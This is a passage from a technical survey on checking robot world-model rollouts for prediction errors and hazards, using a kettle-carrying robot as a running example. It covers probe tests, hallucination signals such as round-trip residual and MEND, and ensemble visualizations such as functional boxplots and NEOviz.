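2. Briefly change the motor commands in the simulator, and check that the probe can detect the effect in the frames that follow.
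3. Make the same change inside the world model, predict five steps ahead, and compare the predicted effect with the one in the simulator.

The comparison is valid only if the probe passes both earlier checks, since otherwise the probe could be at fault. The table gives R² for two video-prediction models, LeWorldModel and PreJEPA. In the second task, a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge.

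| Task and model | Probe reads the current state | Probe reads the simulator's effect | Model predicts the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Running robot, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Spinning finger, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

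On the running robot, LeWorldModel's predictions were worse than assuming that the action had no effect. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, so a check on overall similarity would have missed the failure. But the component that determined speed was almost at right angles to the true effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. PreJEPA instead shrank the effect almost to zero. The low figures for reading the simulator's effect on the running robot mean that the measurement was noisy there, and the size of the failure varied a lot between tasks and between versions of one model. Still, for all 11 versions, the probe did worse on the predicted end state than on the real one.

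Checking reward accuracy didn't reveal such errors either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, a planner that learns from rewards, on the running task. All five predicted reward accurately. The largest was among the best at it, but it had the worst errors on physical quantities and planned badly. This shows that a developer can't rely on reward accuracy as a test, although five related models on one task can't establish a rule.

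For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded real robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. They gave each world model the first image and the recorded actions, then compared the generated video with the recording. Most episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which around 40% failed. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it picking the fruit up.

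To score outcomes, a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) checked the last frame of each attempt against criteria such as whether the gripper is holding the green cup. A separate score measures how closely the arms and objects keep to their real positions. The benchmark's scores agreed with human preferences in 88% to 93% of comparisons between pairs of videos. These are the results for the AgiBot G2 robot under human control, on a scale from 0 to 100:

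| World model | Outcomes, first 30 seconds | Outcomes, whole episode | Positions, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 29.4 |

GE-Sim 2.0, the best model, also scored 97.0 for placing the robot's arms correctly in all three camera views over whole episodes, but it still got about 40% of the outcome criteria wrong. A reviewer could therefore see the kettle robot's arm follow the right path and wrongly conclude that the water would behave as shown.

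The kettle robot's rollouts last three seconds, a tenth of the shorter period in the table, so their outcomes would probably be more accurate than those reported there. Pouring water was also one of the easier tasks, perhaps because a cup is large and easy to locate, while picking fruit was the hardest for GE-Sim 2.0. The criteria cover outcomes such as whether liquid went into the cup or onto the tabletop, and none of the tasks involves an injury.

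*WorldSimProbe* (Co, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined sample videos from six robot world models and found that the models rarely missed a contact that should have happened, but far more often invented one. To measure invented contacts, the researchers created scenes in which the robot does not touch the object by moving the object, altering the actions or adding a duplicate object. They used a conventional simulator to confirm that there was no contact. They then tracked a point on the object in the generated video and counted an invented contact if the point moved more than a set distance.

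An invented grasp is dangerous because it can hide a dropped kettle from the reviewer, whereas an invented collision only causes a false alarm. If models do miss few contacts, collisions may be among the hazards that rollouts show best. However, the finding that they miss few contacts comes from a preliminary look at samples rather than a count, and it covers contact with ordinary task objects, not people.

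Co and colleagues also replayed actions from one task in the scene of another. The models followed these less familiar movements less accurately, which fits the result for MuZero. A planner that draws random candidate plans will produce many movements unlike anything in the recordings, so the reviewer should expect worse predictions for them.

### What happens after someone corrects a rollout

A reviewer who notices a mistake, such as water missing from the kettle, might want to correct it and see what follows. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a correction lasts. For one step, they replaced part of a world model's internal state with the values it would have had if the model had seen the real frame. They then let the model continue without further correction.

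The main example uses STORM, a transformer-based world model, on the platform game CoinRun. In one event, the correction raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%, a gain of 24.2 points. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the correction, a gain of 8.7 points. Across all 47 test levels, STORM gained an average of 6.2 points immediately and 3.4 points over the next eight steps.

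The correction improved later predictions in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, but in five of them the average gain was smaller for predictions further ahead. A correct frame midway through a rollout therefore doesn't guarantee that later frames will be correct.

This kind of correction also needs the real frame, which nobody has before the robot acts. Yao and colleagues tried ten editing methods that infer the correction without it. The correction from the real frame beat the best of them in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. The inferred corrections also transferred poorly to new episodes and levels. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 25 helped on the validation data but did harm on the test data. For now, a reviewer who finds a bad frame would do better to discard the rest of the rollout than to repair it.

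The researchers also traced where a correction is stored. In DIAMOND, most of its lasting effect passed through the newest generated frame. In DreamerV3, an earlier version of the Dreamer agent, it passed through the recurrent memory, which is a running summary of the past. In STORM, it passed through both. If errors persist in the same way, an error in DIAMOND should mostly show in the picture, while an error in DreamerV3 could stay in memory and affect the picture only later.

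### Error signals from a single world model

All these tests need the real outcome. Before the robot moves, a reviewer needs a signal that can be computed from the prediction itself. Hansen and Wang developed three such signals, each aimed at a different kind of hallucination:

- **Perceptual hallucination.** The encoder and decoder misrepresent the real image before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may draw the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data.
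- **Action-marginalized hallucination.** The model ignores the action and shows a typical future. To detect this, the researchers swap actions between sequences. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the action as ignored.
- **Scene-diverging hallucination.** Something physically impossible happens during a longer rollout. In Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

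The signals need no labelled errors and no extra training. With ẑ for the predicted latent state, E for the encoder and D for the decoder, they are:

```
u_r = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖
u_f = average of ‖c[k] − c[k−1]‖ over the second half of the substeps k
u_s = variance of ẑ across N random seeds, with the same past and action
```

The tokenizer round-trip residual, u_r, measures how much a predicted state changes when the tokenizer decodes it into an image and encodes that image again. The change is small for familiar scenes because the encoder and decoder can reproduce them. It is larger when the prediction contains something they cannot represent well, such as an invented object.

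Flow instability, u_f, is based on how the model generates a state. Like DIAMOND, the model removes noise over several substeps, and at each substep k it has an estimate, c[k], of the finished state. This estimate settles quickly when the past and the action clearly determine the result, and keeps changing when they don't.

Inter-seed variance, u_s, is the spread among several predictions of the same step, all made by one trained model from different random noise.

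All three signals also rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is right. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by m, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next for that task. For example, a robot swinging its arm might have a signal of 0.6 and a typical change of 0.3, which gives a score of 2. For a robot holding a kettle still, a signal of 0.3 and a typical change of 0.1 would give a score of 3. The kettle case is more suspicious, even though its raw signal is lower.

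They tested the signals on about 9,000 sequences of 24 frames that they had kept out of training. The measure of accuracy was how much closer the rollout came to the real frames, pixel by pixel, than a video that simply repeated the last known frame. The rank correlation between each signal and this measure was about 0.80 in strength, with higher signals for worse rollouts. (A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists, and a value of 1 means the orders match exactly.)

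They also measured how well the signals separate hallucinations from other cases, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen hallucination than for a randomly chosen other case. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal would score 1.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
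| Round-trip residual, divided by m | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by m | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, divided by m | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion m alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Flow instability, not divided | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The figures for diverging scenes are less impressive than they look, because scene motion alone scores 0.927. Scene motion probably scores so well because "diverging" covers any rollout that does no better than repeating the last frame. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat in a nearly still scene, so still scenes will often count as diverging, and dividing by m raises the signal in those same scenes. The signals add more for ignored actions, where all three clearly beat scene motion.

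The AUROC test also seems to compare whole tasks rather than moments within a task. Every sequence from a given task has the same number of training frames, so that number could score above 0.5 only by separating one task from another. A reviewer of the kettle robot has the harder problem of telling good rollouts from bad ones within one kitchen and one task. The correlation of 0.80 uses error over the whole image, so it provides little information about errors in a stream of water that covers 0.25% of the frame.

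Better evidence comes from ten simulated tasks that Hansen and Wang left out of training. On these, the model's rollouts were on average 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame, and the corrected round-trip residual was 3.86. They then used the residual to choose 50 new recordings per task and trained the model further on them. The residual fell to 1.14 as the rollouts improved to 3.0 decibels better than repeating the last frame. Recordings of people playing worked slightly better than those chosen with the residual, so the residual is a useful guide to what data is missing but not the best available one.

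### Finding the wrong part of an image

Alrasheed and colleagues took a different approach in MEND and trained a second network to judge predictions. This network never sees the world model's output during training. It learns from real transitions, as follows:

1. Take a real latent state z and the real state z′ that came next.
2. Add random noise to z′, so that it becomes z′ + σε, where ε is the noise and σ sets its strength.
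3. Train the network s to point back towards the clean state, by making s(z′ + σε | z, σ) as close as possible to −ε/σ.

The trained network gives an arrow for any proposed next state. The arrow points towards states that could really follow from z, and it is longer the further away they are. The set of arrows is called a score field. To check a prediction, the researchers compute

```
D = ‖s(ẑ | z)‖²
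```

and compare the result with its usual value for correct predictions. Each frame consists of 196 patches with one arrow per patch, so the same calculation also gives a map of where the image is likely to be wrong.

In tests on two simple simulated navigation tasks, MEND reached an AUROC of 0.801 on Wall and 0.691 on PointMaze. A simpler method that fits a single bell curve to valid states reached 0.648 and 0.631. Predictions with above-median error counted as wrong, so half were wrong by construction. The scores therefore measure how well MEND separates larger errors from smaller ones, and they don't establish whether it can find a few serious errors among thousands of good predictions.

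An AUROC of 0.80 would still leave a reviewer with a lot of work. If the scores of good and bad predictions follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 90% of the bad predictions would also flag about 54% of the good ones. With an AUROC of 0.94, a threshold that catches the same share of bad predictions would flag about 18% of the good ones.

The map of errors may be more useful than the overall score. The fifth of the patches rated most suspicious (about 39 of 196) contained about a third of the total error in one-step predictions and more than 80% in long rollouts. A display could therefore direct the reviewer to a small part of the image, though experiments with readers are needed to find the best way to draw such a warning. The map was more accurate on PointMaze than on Wall because the errors in PointMaze were concentrated around the small moving agent, even though overall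 detection was worse on PointMaze.

MEND's main weakness is that it ignores the action, so it can detect a dissolving wall but not a plausible state that a different action would have produced. Alrasheed and colleagues tried adding a check that inferred the action from the predicted change and compared it with the real one. Its AUROC was 0.490, no better than chance, because the world model had used the real action to make its prediction, so even wrong predictions tended to match it. Viewers will also have trouble with the plausible errors that MEND misses. MEND is strongest on impossible scenes, which viewers have a fair chance of spotting without help.

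### Disagreement between separately trained models

Disagreement between separately trained models is a more familiar signal. Vakalis used the five versions of PreJEPA to measure how much it weakens away from the training data. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the actual error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random.

The result varied between types of model. In a later test that mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlation was 0.776 for three versions of TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for three of LeWorldModel. Vakalis found that adding a second score for how far a situation is from the training data helped slightly with PreJEPA, but the same formula made the ranking slightly worse for both of the other models. A developer would have to test any such combination on each new model.

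It's tempting to compare these correlations with the 0.80 that Hansen and Wang report, but the models, tasks and definitions of error are all different. Their 9,000 sequences also came from tasks the model had trained on, which is where disagreement does well too. No study here runs all the signals on the same rollouts. The practical differences are clearer:

| Signal | What it needs | What it can miss |
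|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | The encoder and decoder | A wrong scene that looks familiar, such as a dry lap in place of a wet one |
| Flow instability | A model that generates states in several substeps | A wrong prediction on which the model settles quickly |
| Inter-seed variance | Several predictions from one model | A mistake that every seed repeats |
| MEND | A second network trained on real transitions | A possible state that the given action would not produce |
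| Disagreement between models | Several trained models | A mistake that all the models learned from the same data |

### Errors on which every sample agrees

The most serious gap in these signals is that they can miss an error that appears in every sample. A kettle model with a success prior may show a dry lap in all 20 rollouts of a plan that really spills. The variance between seeds is then close to zero. The round-trip residual is low because dry laps are common in the training recordings, and flow instability is low if the model settles on this outcome quickly. MEND does not flag the state because a dry lap could well follow from the present situation. Other models trained on the same recordings will probably show a dry lap too.

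Long rollouts may make this worse. According to Vakalis, Berger and colleagues found that disagreement between recurrent world models could fall during a rollout while the physical error grew, possibly because predictions drift back towards familiar states, where all the models agree. A reviewer who watched only the disagreement would become more confident as the rollout became less accurate.

The invented grasps in *WorldOracle* could be errors of this kind, since successful grasps are common in training data. Nobody seems to have checked whether the error signals rise when a model invents a grasp. The test would be fairly simple because the benchmark already includes recordings of failed attempts. Until someone runs it, a low error signal is weak evidence that a grasp shown in a rollout would succeed.

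Running the same actions outside the world model would expose such errors. A developer can also try to prevent them by adding recordings of failures to the training data. Duan and colleagues made sure that about 20% of the attempts in their training data were failed or poor, so that models could learn what failure looks like. GE-Sim 2.0 trained on this data and still met only 60% of the outcome criteria over whole episodes, so adding failures doesn't prevent the errors by itself.

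### An unreliable prediction is not the same as a hazardous one

These signals all estimate whether a prediction is wrong, not whether the predicted event would hurt anyone. If a plan swings the kettle into the person's knee, and the model was trained on enough collisions to predict this one correctly, every rollout shows the collision and every error signal is low. The signals rise, however, when a plan carries the kettle safely past a curtain with an unusual pattern that the model can't reproduce.

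A display that ranked plans by error signal alone would put the curtain first and the collision last. Finding the collision takes a person or a classifier trained to recognise hazards. The error signal is useful for judging rollouts that look safe. If no hazard is visible and the signal is high, the reviewer has learned very little about the plan and should ask for another test before letting the robot move. If a hazard is visible and the signal is high, the hazard may be a false alarm, but with boiling water it would still be sensible to choose another plan.

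## Visualization methods for simulation ensembles and their case studies

A reviewer of the kettle robot has to find the few hazardous rollouts among 1,280. Simulation scientists usually handle such problems by reducing each run to something small, such as a curve, an outline or a row of numbers, and drawing many runs in one picture, rather than by watching video. A reviewer could do the same with rollouts, as long as the reduced form still shows the hazard and the world model outputs the quantities to draw.

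### Overlaid curves

The simplest display, which forecasters call a spaghetti plot, draws one curve per ensemble member on shared axes. In one example, *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction*, a training text for weather forecasters, traces the 1004-hectopascal line of air pressure across the United States in each of several forecasts. The closer together the lines are, the more the forecasts agree. For the kettle robot, the obvious version puts time on the horizontal axis and the distance between kettle and person on the vertical axis, so a curve that falls to zero shows a collision.

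A spaghetti plot shows every ensemble member, which is useful when hazards are rare, but it quickly becomes crowded. *A Visual Sensitivity Analysis for Parameter-Augmented Ensembles of Curves* (Ribés, Pouderoux and Iooss, 2020) shows 1,500 curves of water height from a hydraulics simulation, which overlap too heavily to analyse. The 1,280 kettle curves would look much the same. A curve that dropped well below the others would still stand out, but an oddly shaped one among them probably wouldn't.

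Someone also has to decide what an ensemble plot shows. In *Uncertainty-Oriented Ensemble Data Visualization and Exploration using Variable Spatial Spreading*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) observed two weather and climate experts at work. A plot with 11 contour levels was cluttered and still did not show an interesting structure, which appeared when all the levels shifted by half the spacing between them.

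One of the experts also warned against reading a wide spread as high uncertainty, because it can mean that the plotted value changes steeply there. The same mistake is easy to make with a robot's rollouts. If one rollout runs a tenth of a second behind an otherwise identical one, the timing is equally uncertain throughout, but their distance curves are 10 cm apart while the kettle moves towards the person at 100 cm per second and 1 cm apart while it moves at 10 cm per second.

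### Band depth and boxplots for curves

A statistical summary can replace the tangle, but it needs a way to rank whole curves from typical to unusual. The usual ranking is band depth. Take any two curves from the ensemble and call the area between them their band. Another curve is inside the band if it stays between the two at every time. Its band depth is the share of pairs whose band contains it:

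```
depth(g) = (pairs whose band contains g at every time) / (all pairs)
```

Suppose the kettle robot makes five rollouts of one plan, and we measure the kettle's distance from the person at three times in each. In rollout E, the kettle ends up 5 cm from the person.

| Rollout | Distances (cm) | Band depth | Modified band depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 40, 30 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 52, 43, 34 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
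| C | 54, 46, 38 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 56, 49, 42 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| E | 50.5, 41, 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Five curves make ten pairs. Each curve belongs to four pairs and counts as inside their bands, so it scores at least 0.4. B also lies inside the bands of A and C, A and D, C and E, and D and E, for a score of 0.8. C lies inside three other bands and scores 0.7. A, D and E lie inside no others, so they score 0.4. Depth alone therefore doesn't single out E, the dangerous rollout, because D has the same score and keeps the kettle furthest away.

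Sun and Genton (2011), in *Functional Boxplots*, draw the deepest curve as the median, shade the band covered by the deepest half of the curves, and add a fence 1.5 times the band's width above and below it. They treat any curve that crosses the fence as an outlier. Nagy, Mrkvicka and Elias (2024) note in *Which depth to use to construct functional boxplots?* that the fenced area is four times as wide as the band. *Visualization tools for uncertainty and sensitivity analyses on thermal-hydraulic transients* (2014) applies the same plot to simulated reactor transients.

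With B and C as the central half, the calculation is:

| Time | Band between B and C (cm) | Fence (cm) | Outside the fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 to 54 | 49 to 57 | none |
| Second | 43 to 46 | 38.5 to 50.5 | none |
| Third | 34 to 38 | 28 to 44 | E, at 5 |

The plot flags only E, but this result depends on rounding. The central band contains half of the five curves, and the example rounds two and a half down to two. Rounding up would add a third curve, and A, D and E tie for that place on band depth.

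Modified band depth (last column of the first table) can break such ties by measuring the share of time that a curve spends inside each band. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to draw functional boxplots of how agents' scores change over time. In the table, modified band depth ranks E third, because E lies between other curves at two of the three times. The central band then stretches down to 5 cm at the third time, so the lower fence falls below zero and the plot flags no outliers.

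A larger ensemble can have the same problem. Suppose one of 20 rollouts stays in the middle of the group for 27 of its 30 steps and hits the person in the last three. If the other rollouts keep their order, modified band depth still places this rollout in the deepest half. The shaded band will reach zero at the end, which shows the collision but makes it look like part of the normal range.

According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python statistics library, a single point outside the fence is enough to flag a curve, so noisy data may need smoothing. Without it, one tracking error could set off a false alarm. But smoothing can also remove a brief hazard. A five-step average would turn one reading of 5 cm among readings of 41 cm into 33.8 cm, which is inside the fence at the third time.

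The choice of variable matters even more. Suppose the kettle's height above the floor stays at 88, 89, 91 and 92 cm in rollouts A to D, and at 90 cm in E. On a plot of height, E has the highest band depth of the five, 0.8, so the boxplot shows it as the most typical rollout, even though it is the one in which someone is nearly scalded.

### Outlines, paths and alignment

Some hazards are easier to draw as a shape. Whitaker, Mirzargar and Kirby (2013), in *Contour Boxplots*, extended band depth to outlines, such as the −15°C line on each of several forecast maps. Their method has four steps:

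1. For each run, mark the region that the outline encloses.
2. For each pair of other runs, find the area that their regions share and the area that they cover together.
3. Count the outline as inside the pair's band if its region contains all of the shared area and nothing outside the combined area.
4. Rank the outlines by the share of pairs that contain them, and draw any outline that no pair contains as an outlier.

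Small ensembles with varied shapes would produce too many outliers, so the method tolerates a small mismatch in step 3.

This would suit spills well. The region would be whatever is wet at the end of a rollout. If 19 of 20 rollouts stay dry, no pair of dry rollouts can contain the wet one, so the plot marks it as an outlier, which means only that it is unusual. The same rule without the tolerance, applied to the five distance curves, would flag A and D as well as E, because no pair of other curves contains them either.

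Boxplots of this kind have an advantage over averages because the median is always one of the rollouts, so the reviewer can play it as a clip. Whitaker and colleagues compared 40 simulations of fluid flowing past a disc and found that the average outline flattened the eddies into a shape that no simulation had produced. An average would be worse for a robot. If the robot carries the kettle to the left of the person in half the rollouts and to the right in the other half, the average path goes through the person.

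*Curve Boxplot* (Mirzargar, Whitaker and Kirby, 2014) compares paths through space by their positions at matching points. On a map, the positions of three paths at each matching point form a triangle, and a fourth path is inside their band where its own position lies within the triangle. Someone has to define which points match, and the choice affects what the plot reveals. In a test on 50 simulated hurricane tracks, matching by time made the plot more sensitive to storms with unusual speeds, while matching by distance travelled made it more sensitive to unusual shapes and positions. If a plan moves a kettle along the usual path at twice the usual speed, the kettle may well spill, and matching by distance travelled would hide the unusual speed.

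A newer measure, *Curve Band Depth* (2026), compares curves in a plane without matching points between them, but it also relies on a definition of what is typical. For a set of concentric circles, it ranks the innermost as the most central, while a variant ranks a medium-sized one as the most central.

In *Evaluating Contour Band Depth as a Method for Understanding Ensemble Uncertainty*, Santer and colleagues (2023) independently tested contour boxplots on storm forecasts, with less favourable results than in the inventors' demonstrations. The method sometimes gave more insight into spatial differences between forecasts than standard methods did, but its value had "clear limitations" and its choice of outliers wasn't always intuitive. It had particular trouble with small storm cells inside a larger weather system. It might have similar trouble with a thin stream of water beside a large moving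 arm if one outline had to cover both.

### Clusters and representative rollouts

*Coherent Visualization of 2D Scalar Field Contour Ensembles With Probabilistic Latent Space* (2026) points out that most depth methods assume the members form a single group. Under this assumption, a hazardous rollout can become the median. Suppose ten rollouts pass to the left of a person, ten pass to the right and one goes straight into the person, without any of the paths crossing. The colliding path lies between all 100 left-right pairs, more than any other path does. It therefore has the greatest depth, and a boxplot draws it as the typical outcome.

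Clustering avoids this by first dividing the members into groups. The software measures the distance between every pair of rollouts, groups those close together and picks one from the middle of each group. If the kettle robot's 1,280 rollouts were divided into ten groups, a reviewer could watch a three-second clip from each group in 30 seconds.

Showing only the most central rollout in each group saves time but makes rare events easy to miss. If one rollout in a group contains a spill and the other 127 are safe, the one with the spill will almost never be the most central, so the reviewer sees a safe clip and assumes that it represents all 128. Also showing the rollout furthest from the center of each group would take another 30 seconds and would catch some of these cases, but only if the software's distance measure places rollouts with spills far from the others.

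In *Visual Ensemble Analysis of Fluid Flow in Porous Media across Simulation Codes*, Bauer, Ngo and colleagues (2023) compared nine research groups' simulations of carbon dioxide injected underground. They first had to put all nine simulations on the same grid and fill in missing time steps. Two common measures, Euclidean and Wasserstein distance, became less accurate as they included more time steps and dimensions, and could miss important details. A measure learned from the simulations gave better displays, but the team concluded that no single measure suits every purpose.

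Rollouts from one world model already share a grid, but a simple distance between images gives every pixel the same weight. Two rollouts that differ only in a stream covering 120 pixels are nearly identical by this measure, while a shift in the robot arm's shadow could separate two equally safe ones. Distances between latent states may have the same weakness. In Vakalis's tests, the overall change in the latent state looked nearly right while the part that determined speed was badly wrong.

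*ASEVis* (Evers, Wittkowski and Linsen, 2022) lets the user write the measure. The team applied it to simulations of seven self-propelled particles that can rotate but not move from their places. Each particle's orientation takes three numbers, so the system's state at any moment is 21 numbers, a little like a very small latent state. To separate runs that settled into a repeating pattern from runs that didn't, the team first measured the distance from the starting state, but this gave no meaningful result for the runs that never repeated. After several revisions, they used the smallest distance at which a run returned to an earlier state, which separated the two types clearly.

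In this case, the user looked at individual runs, noticed a difference and then wrote a measure for it. A reviewer of rollouts could work in the same order, but only if at least one of the clips they watch contains the hazard.

### Filtering and tracing outcomes to inputs

A parallel coordinates plot gives every quantity its own vertical axis and draws each run as a line that crosses all the axes. For the kettle robot, the axes might be route height, top speed, fill level, greatest tilt and smallest distance to the person. The reviewer can drag along the last axis to keep only the rollouts that come within 10 cm of the person. If the remaining lines all cross the speed axis near the top, high speed is a likely cause.

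The plot is more useful when it is linked to other views, so that a selection in one highlights the same runs in the rest. Ribés and colleagues built such a system for engineers:

1. Reduce each curve to a point on a flat map, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the curves differ most.
2. Estimate how densely the points fill each part of the map.
3. Outline the densest region that holds 50% of the estimated probability and a larger one that holds 95%, and treat points outside the larger region as possible outliers.
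4. Convert the regions back into bands around the original curves, and connect each point to a parallel coordinates plot of the inputs that produced it.

Separate groups of runs appear as separate peaks on the map, whereas a boxplot based on depth would not show them. The user can select a peak and see which inputs led to it. But a hazard that adds little to the overall variation among the curves may disappear in the first step. A region meant to hold 95% of the runs also leaves out about 75 of 1,500, even when nothing is wrong with them.

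A sensitivity view goes further and calculates how much each input matters. A common measure is the first-order Sobol index:

```
S_i = Var( average of Y for each value of X_i ) / Var(Y)
```

Here Y is the outcome, X_i is one of the inputs, and Var is the variance. An index of 0.6 means the input alone accounts for 60% of the variance in the outcome.

This measure can miss a hazard that depends on a combination of inputs. Suppose the kettle's route and the person's leg are each independently on the left or the right with equal probability, and a collision happens whenever the sides match. Half the rollouts collide whichever side the route or the leg is on, so the index for each is zero, although the two together completely determine the outcome. The tool in *Interactive Visual Analysis of Spatial Sensitivities* (Evers, Leistikow and colleagues, 2024) can also calculate the effects of combinations.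 It calculates sensitivity at every point in space, so a doctor planning a treatment could check whether the outcome is sensitive near tissue at risk.

That tool needs numerical inputs that vary continuously, such as a planner's route height and speed. Random seeds are unsuitable because their numerical order has no useful meaning. Sensitivity views can therefore help explain why some of the 64 plans are more dangerous than others, but not why one of the 20 rollouts of a single plan went wrong.

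They can also expose a faulty model. If changing the fill level from empty to full doesn't change the predicted spills, the world model probably does not account for the water, even if its videos look realistic.

### NEOviz: searching for rare asteroid impacts

Of the systems here, the closest to hazard review is one for asteroids. Lan, Ejdbo and colleagues (2024), in *NEOviz*, built it with an expert from the B612 Foundation, which works on protecting the Earth from impacts. Telescopes measure an asteroid's position across the sky much better than its distance, so many orbits fit the same observations, and perhaps only a few of them hit the Earth. NEOviz displays them as follows:

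1. Fit the best orbit to the observations available on a chosen date, along with an estimate of the uncertainty in position and velocity.
2. Draw 10,000 variant orbits from that uncertainty and calculate where each one leads.
3. At each time step, project the 10,000 positions onto a plane at right angles to the average direction of travel, and find the smallest ellipse that encloses them all.
4. Join the ellipses into a tube, and colour its surface by how densely the variants crowd towards each side.

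The third step differs from a boxplot in that its ellipse is meant to enclose every trajectory. Lan and colleagues considered fitting the ellipse to the general spread of the points, but rejected this because it might leave some trajectories out. Because impacts are so rare, those could be the ones that lead to an impact.

The main case study is the asteroid Apophis. On 27 December 2004, astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2029 at 2.7%, though later observations ruled the impact out. In an ensemble based only on the observations available on that date, 115 of the 10,000 variants (1.15%) hit the Earth. A batch of 20 variants would have had only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one impact.

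The 115 variants that hit the Earth are hidden inside the large tube. The software finds them by calculating which orbits meet the Earth, then draws a second tube around only those. The user can make the outer tube transparent to see the inner one, open a cross-section to see where the impacts cluster, and switch to a map of where they would land. A version of the map weighted by population highlights cities such as Tripoli, Riyadh and Bangkok.

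The calculation finds the hazard, and the display helps people understand it. The inner tube had an unexpected bump, which Lan and colleagues traced to the Earth's gravity acting on slow-moving variants. Similarly, a program could select every rollout in which the kettle touches the person, and nested tubes would show where those rollouts separate from the safe ones. This would help a designer fix a dangerous plan, but the program would find only the hazards that someone had defined.

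The orbits in NEOviz follow well-tested physics, and their uncertainty comes from measurement errors that astronomers know how to estimate. The share of variants that hit the Earth is therefore a reasonable estimate of the real risk. A robot's reviewer may not be able to estimate the risk of a spill this way, because the rollouts come from a learned model.

The flat cross-sections hide whether each variant arrives early or late, because they move it along its path to a common plane. Two of the experts who tried NEOviz had reservations about this. Timing matters just as much in a kitchen, because a kettle and a leg can pass through the same spot a second apart without touching.

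A robotics team could most directly copy NEOviz's replay of old predictions. For the asteroid Duende, which passed about 27,700 km above the Earth's surface in February 2013, Lan and colleagues compared two tubes. The one based on observations from 11 months earlier was much wider than the Earth and overlapped it, while the one from five days before the flyby was narrower and missed it. After a robot accident, a team could likewise generate rollouts from what the robot had observed at the time and check whether a reviewer would have had any warning.

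### When the rollout is only a video

All these displays start from measurements, and a rollout that consists only of video doesn't contain them in usable form.

| Display | What each rollout must supply | What goes wrong with video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti plot, functional boxplot | One comparable number at each time | Someone has to choose the number and measure it in every frame |
| Contour boxplot | A region on a shared grid | The decoder may leave out the water that defines the region |
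| Curve boxplot, NEOviz tube | The position of a tracked object, with matching times | One camera gives a poor measure of depth, and objects can pass out of sight |
| Clusters | A meaningful distance from every other rollout | Large, harmless changes in the image outweigh small, dangerous ones |
| Parallel coordinates, sensitivity view | Numerical outcomes and the inputs behind them | The inputs may be known, but the outcomes need measuring |

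Object-tracking software can supply some of these numbers. A probe trained on the latent states could supply others, though probes did worst on a small moving ball in a busy scene. Errors in these numbers carry over into the display. If the estimated distance between kettle and person can be 10 cm off, a curve that ends at 5 cm could be a near miss, a collision or a fairly comfortable gap. Asteroid trackers also measure depth poorly, but NEOviz spreads its variants according to an explicit estimate of that error, and a video comes with no such estimate.

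Turning a rollout into a curve also prevents the reviewer from seeing that the kettle dissolved halfway through or that the tracker jumped to a different object, so each curve should link back to its clip. Checking the clips behind a few suspicious curves takes seconds and relies less on memory than comparing many clips directly. Evers, Wittkowski and Linsen added static plots to ASEVis partly because comparing animations becomes more demanding as their number grows.

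### What expert case studies leave unmeasured

Most of the support for these systems comes from demonstrations and expert comments. For NEOviz, experts had a tutorial, watched a demonstration of the Apophis case and gave their opinions. The paper reports four interviews in one place and five in another. One of the experts was the director of the B612 Foundation, which had helped with the design. Mirzargar and colleagues presented curve boxplots to about ten specialists at the US National Hurricane Center. The evidence for ASEVis is a single use case. *Visually Comparing Weather Features in Forecasts* describes WeaVER, a forecasting tool whose prototypes went through three feedback sessions with the developers' own collaborators.

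Such studies are useful for improving a design. The hurricane specialists explained that, for some purposes, a storm's shape and landfall matter more than its speed, which affects how the software should match the tracks. They also liked having a real track as the median, because an average track might be physically impossible. The bump in the inner tube fascinated two of the asteroid experts, so the display showed experienced people something new.

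None of this gives a miss rate. In the Apophis demonstration, the software had already found and coloured the 115 impacts, so the experts had nothing to search for or miss. They knew the case in advance, and a collaborating expert had chosen it as a good test of what the system could do. No comparison group used a simpler display, so the comments can't establish that NEOviz helps people find more hazards or find them sooner.

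Even if the experts had searched for hazards, a handful of them would be too few to measure how often people miss one. If five people each looked for one hidden hazard and all found it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten people, it could be as high as 26%. *Guide to the Curve Boxplot Visualizations*, from the US atmospheric research consortium UCAR, explains these plots to people who follow hurricane forecasts, but a display's popularity with specialists doesn't establish that readers interpret it correctly. That takes controlled experiments.

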